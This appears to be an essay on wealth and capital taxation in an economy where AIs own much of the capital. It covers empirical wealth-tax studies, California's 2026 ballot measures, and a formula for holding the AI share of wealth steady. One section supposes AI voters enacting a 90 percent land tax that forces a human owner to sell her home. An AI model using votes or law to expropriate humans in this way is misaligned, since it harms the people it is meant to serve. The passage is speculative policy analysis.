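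People move more readily within a country than between countries. When Spain's regions regained control of the wealth tax in 2011, Madrid charged nothing. David Agrawal, Dirk Foremny and Clara Martínez-Toledano found that the number of wealthy people registered there rose by about 10 percent relative to other regions over the next five years. The response was much larger in Switzerland, where Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that when a canton cut its rate by one percentage point, the wealth its residents reported rose by at least 43 percent within about six years. Only about a quarter of the increase came from people moving. Swiss taxpayers report their own financial wealth, so some of the rest may be wealth they had previously hidden.

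These studies suggest that governments can tax rich people's wealth at about 1 percent without most of them leaving. They are much weaker evidence about AIs, because family and friends give people reasons to stay, whereas an AI that owned assets through a company might change its tax residence by filing a form. A tax on machines in the country where they operate would be harder to avoid if they needed land, power stations or chip factories that only a few countries had.

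Patel worries that a 0.5 percent wealth tax would creep upwards, citing American income tax, whose top rates have reached about 40 percent, or more than 50 percent with some state taxes. But among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the number with an annual wealth tax fell from twelve in 1990 to four in 2017. Competition and lobbying have so far pushed these taxes down more often than up, though governments may behave differently when wages no longer bring in much revenue.

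### California's vote on a billionaire tax

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. A health workers' union proposed it and expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. It would have applied to people who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, so nobody could have escaped it by leaving during the campaign.

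Voters rejected California's wealth tax by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to the count in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times what supporters spent but only about 0.4 percent of what the tax was supposed to raise. Governor Gavin Newsom and other prominent Democrats also opposed it, arguing that a one-time tax would not solve the state's lasting budget problems. That is also a reason to doubt that California would have taxed wealth only once.

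The result was not a vote against taxing the rich in general. According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000 in the same election, and voters in Washington State kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income over $1 million. Opponents of Proposition 40 had warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their future income tax payments.

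Californians also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which forbids new taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, report that billionaires provided most of its funding, about $159 million. Its backers advertised it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. State legislators cannot override it, even to pass a milder or better designed tax on assets. Only another popular vote can remove it, and the union has promised to try again in 2028 if the legislature does not fund health care another way.

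### Who would bear the cost

Albrecht thinks a tax on capital would mainly hurt workers, at least while people still earn wages. Savers want a certain return for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. If a tax pushes their return below that, they save less and build fewer machines until machines are scarce enough to earn the old return after tax. With fewer machines, workers produce less and earn less.

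A wealth tax could leave workers worse off even if they receive all of the revenue. In a small example economy with a fixed number of workers, each machine costs $100. The first adds $15 a year to output, and each further one adds 10 cents less than the one before. Savers want at least $5 a year from each machine, so they build 100. Output is about $1,000, which owners and workers split equally. A 2 percent wealth tax then adds $2 to the yearly cost of each machine, so savers need $7 a year from each and build only 80. The government collects $160, but total wages fall by $180, so workers lose $20 even after receiving all of the revenue.

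If savers kept all 100 machines despite the tax, the government would collect $200, wages would not change, and workers would gain the whole $200. Albrecht argues that Trammell and Patel can't easily assume this, because they predict that capital will multiply without limit and go wherever returns are highest, and capital like that is the hardest to tax. A worldwide tax would stop owners from building abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of building anything.

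This is a good reason not to rush into high taxes on capital while most people live on wages. It has less force after full automation, when there are hardly any wages to lose. The harm would then be slower growth, as the economist Tom Holden pointed out in a comment that Tyler Cowen quotes in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026). In today's economy, a tax on capital lowers the level of output without permanently lowering its growth rate, but it would permanently lower the growth rate if machines were the only input.

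Suppose the economy would grow by 15 percent a year without a tax, and a tax takes 2 percent of all capital each year for people to spend. Growth falls to 13 percent, and after 50 years the economy is only 42 percent as large as it would have been. It is still about 450 times its original size, so many people might accept the slower growth.

Holden would rather tax consumption. A flat tax on spending does not penalize saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend the money. Trammell and Patel accept this but object that ownership would still become more concentrated until a few people had everything. A consumption tax with higher rates for big spenders could limit inequality in consumption, but they think it would slow growth about as much as a tax on capital, and that the rich might put off spending in the hope that a later government would lower the rate.

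Cowen suggests taxing things rich people will want in a world with advanced AI, such as homes in the best places, paintings and yachts. He also expects people to live longer and spend much more on health care, most of it local, so governments could tax that too. He doubts that capital will be close to a perfect substitute for labour in the near future, and expects competition to pass many of the gains on to buyers through lower prices.

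His taxes could raise a lot of money in an economy like that. But as Zvi pointed out, they all fall on humans, not AIs. An AI that reinvests everything would owe no tax on yachts or knee operations because it wouldn't buy any, while humans competing with it for land and machines would pay tax every year.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the future into two stages. In the first, labour matters less but humans still do most of the consuming, so taxes on consumption can replace taxes on wages. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of what is valuable and use a growing part of it for their own purposes. Human consumption is then too small a tax base, so governments have to tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a resource that grows by itself, like fish in a lake. If people take a lot now, less remains to grow, so the best tax rate depends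 on how much they care about the future.

### The tax that would keep the human share steady

The tax needed to keep AIs' share of wealth from growing is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of all wealth that AIs own, and let d be the growth rate of AI wealth minus that of human wealth. Each year, the tax transfers a fraction τ of AI wealth to humans, who add it to their capital.

The tax slows the growth of AI wealth by τ. It also speeds up the growth of human wealth by τ × a/(1 − a), because AIs own a/(1 − a) times as much as humans. Together, these effects narrow the gap by τ/(1 − a). The shares stay constant when this equals d, so the required rate is

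τ = d(1 − a)

If humans spend the proceeds instead, only the first effect remains and the rate has to be the full d. In the example with 20 percent returns, d is 5 percentage points, which gives these yearly rates:

| AI share of wealth | Humans save all the proceeds | Humans save half | Humans spend everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 5% |
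| 99% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 5% |

The rate falls as AIs own more because a small part of their wealth is then large compared with what humans have. When AIs own nine tenths of all wealth, a 0.5 percent annual tax on their share adds 4.5 percent a year to human wealth. Waiting therefore lowers the rate, but it leaves humans with a tenth of all wealth instead of half, and they might no longer have the power to collect the tax.

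Faster growth requires higher tax rates. If capital returned 100 percent a year and humans still spent a quarter of their returns, human wealth would grow 25 percentage points a year more slowly than AI wealth. Holding the AI share at one half would then take a yearly wealth tax of 12.5 percent, even if humans saved all the proceeds.

The law could tax humans and AIs at the same rate. If all of the revenue goes to humans who save it, the required rate is the same as for a tax on AIs alone, because humans get back whatever they pay. But if humans spend the money, the tax slows the growth of both sides' wealth equally and leaves their shares unchanged. How people use the revenue can therefore matter as much as the tax itself. Who receives it also matters, because if AIs qualified for equal payments per person, one that could copy itself might collect most of the money.

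The formula can also be used to estimate the most that a tax on natural resources could achieve. If capital returns 20 percent and resources earn 5 percent of all income, taxing away all resource income would raise 1 percent of total wealth each year. If everyone owned resources in proportion to their other wealth and humans saved the proceeds, this would hold the AI share of wealth at 80 percent and keep the remaining fifth in human hands, though Trammell and Patel are right that it could not stop inequality among humans.

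### When AIs can vote on taxes

All of this assumes that humans set the taxes. If AIs had votes, they could use the same taxes against humans, possibly without breaking any law.

Land would be the most likely target. Suppose a woman lives on an acre where a data centre would pay $1 million a year in rent. She also has $1 million in shares, which earn 20 percent a year. AI voters introduce an annual tax of 90 percent of what each piece of land could earn. She owes $900,000 a year but has an income of only $200,000, so she has to sell. A buyer who wants a 20 percent return would have paid $5 million for the acre before the tax, but will now pay only $500,000 because the tax leaves $100,000 a year of the rent. The tax has cost her $4.5 million, although it applies to every landowner and nobody has taken her title.

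A land tax is attractive because it doesn't slow growth, but it is dangerous to human owners, who cannot move their land and need somewhere to live. A new land tax is also in effect a capital levy on current owners, because the price of land falls as soon as buyers expect the tax.

AIs that own land would pay a land tax too, which might restrain them from supporting one. An AI would gain from the tax only if its share of the government's spending were larger than its share of the land. An AI that owns many chips and no land would gain, but it might worry that landowners would vote for a tax on chips next. Assadi's argument about precedent therefore applies to taxes as well as to theft. Young people today could vote to tax the elderly out of their homes, but they mostly don't, partly because they care about their parents and expect to be old themselves. AIs would share the second reason only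 if they expected to become obsolete.

The simplest protection is to let AIs own property and make contracts but not vote. This works as long as humans control elections. It would be harder to maintain if AIs did nearly all the work and paid nearly all the taxes, since they could then object to taxation without representation, as American colonists did under Britain. If every copy of an AI could vote, humans would soon be a small minority of voters.

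### Whether a constitutional limit could protect both sides

A constitutional cap on taxes could protect AIs' property from human voters and humans' property from AI voters. One possible model is a 1995 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down the country's wealth tax because the tax valued land and buildings too low compared with other assets. The court also suggested that taxes should not take more than about half of what property yields, although it later retreated from this principle.

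A cap of half the return would work well in the examples here. The tax that holds the AI share steady never has to exceed 5 percent of AI wealth, which is a quarter of a 20 percent return. In general, if AI systems and humans earn the same return, the tax never has to take a larger share of AI returns than the share humans spend of their own. The cap would therefore allow this tax as long as humans spend less than half of their returns, and it would block the 90 percent land tax.

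But it would not save the woman's home. Half of the rent a data centre could pay is still $500,000 a year, far more than she can afford. She would need a separate rule, such as an exemption for one home of limited size or the right to postpone the tax until she sells. AIs might accept such an exemption because it would apply to little land. If ten billion people each had a tenth of an acre, their homes would cover about 3 percent of the world's land.

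American experience suggests that constitutional limits on taxing wealth are useful but not permanent. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Hemel and a colleague estimated that Connecticut has 20 times as much household wealth above $5 million per person as West Virginia, so a tax on that wealth would need a rate 20 times as high in West Virginia. Even a 100 percent rate there would mean only 5 percent in Connecticut. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a wealth tax is a direct tax, but if it is, a federal wealth tax is nearly impossible.

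But the Court used the same rule to strike down an income tax in 1895, and by 1913 Americans had amended the Constitution to allow one. Future judges could also interpret the rule narrowly, and a government could ignore it. Hemel adds that if a rule is so strict that it blocks even light taxes on capital, inequality may grow until people demand a much heavier tax. California's Proposition 42 carries this risk because it forbids small taxes on financial assets as well as large ones.

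A cap on wealth taxes is more likely to last if it protects AIs as well as humans, because some AIs would then have their own reasons to defend it. Older models with savings would need it for protection from newer models that could outvote them, and AIs that owned mostly land would need it for protection from AIs that owned mostly chips. If the cap protected only humans, it would depend on their ability to enforce it.
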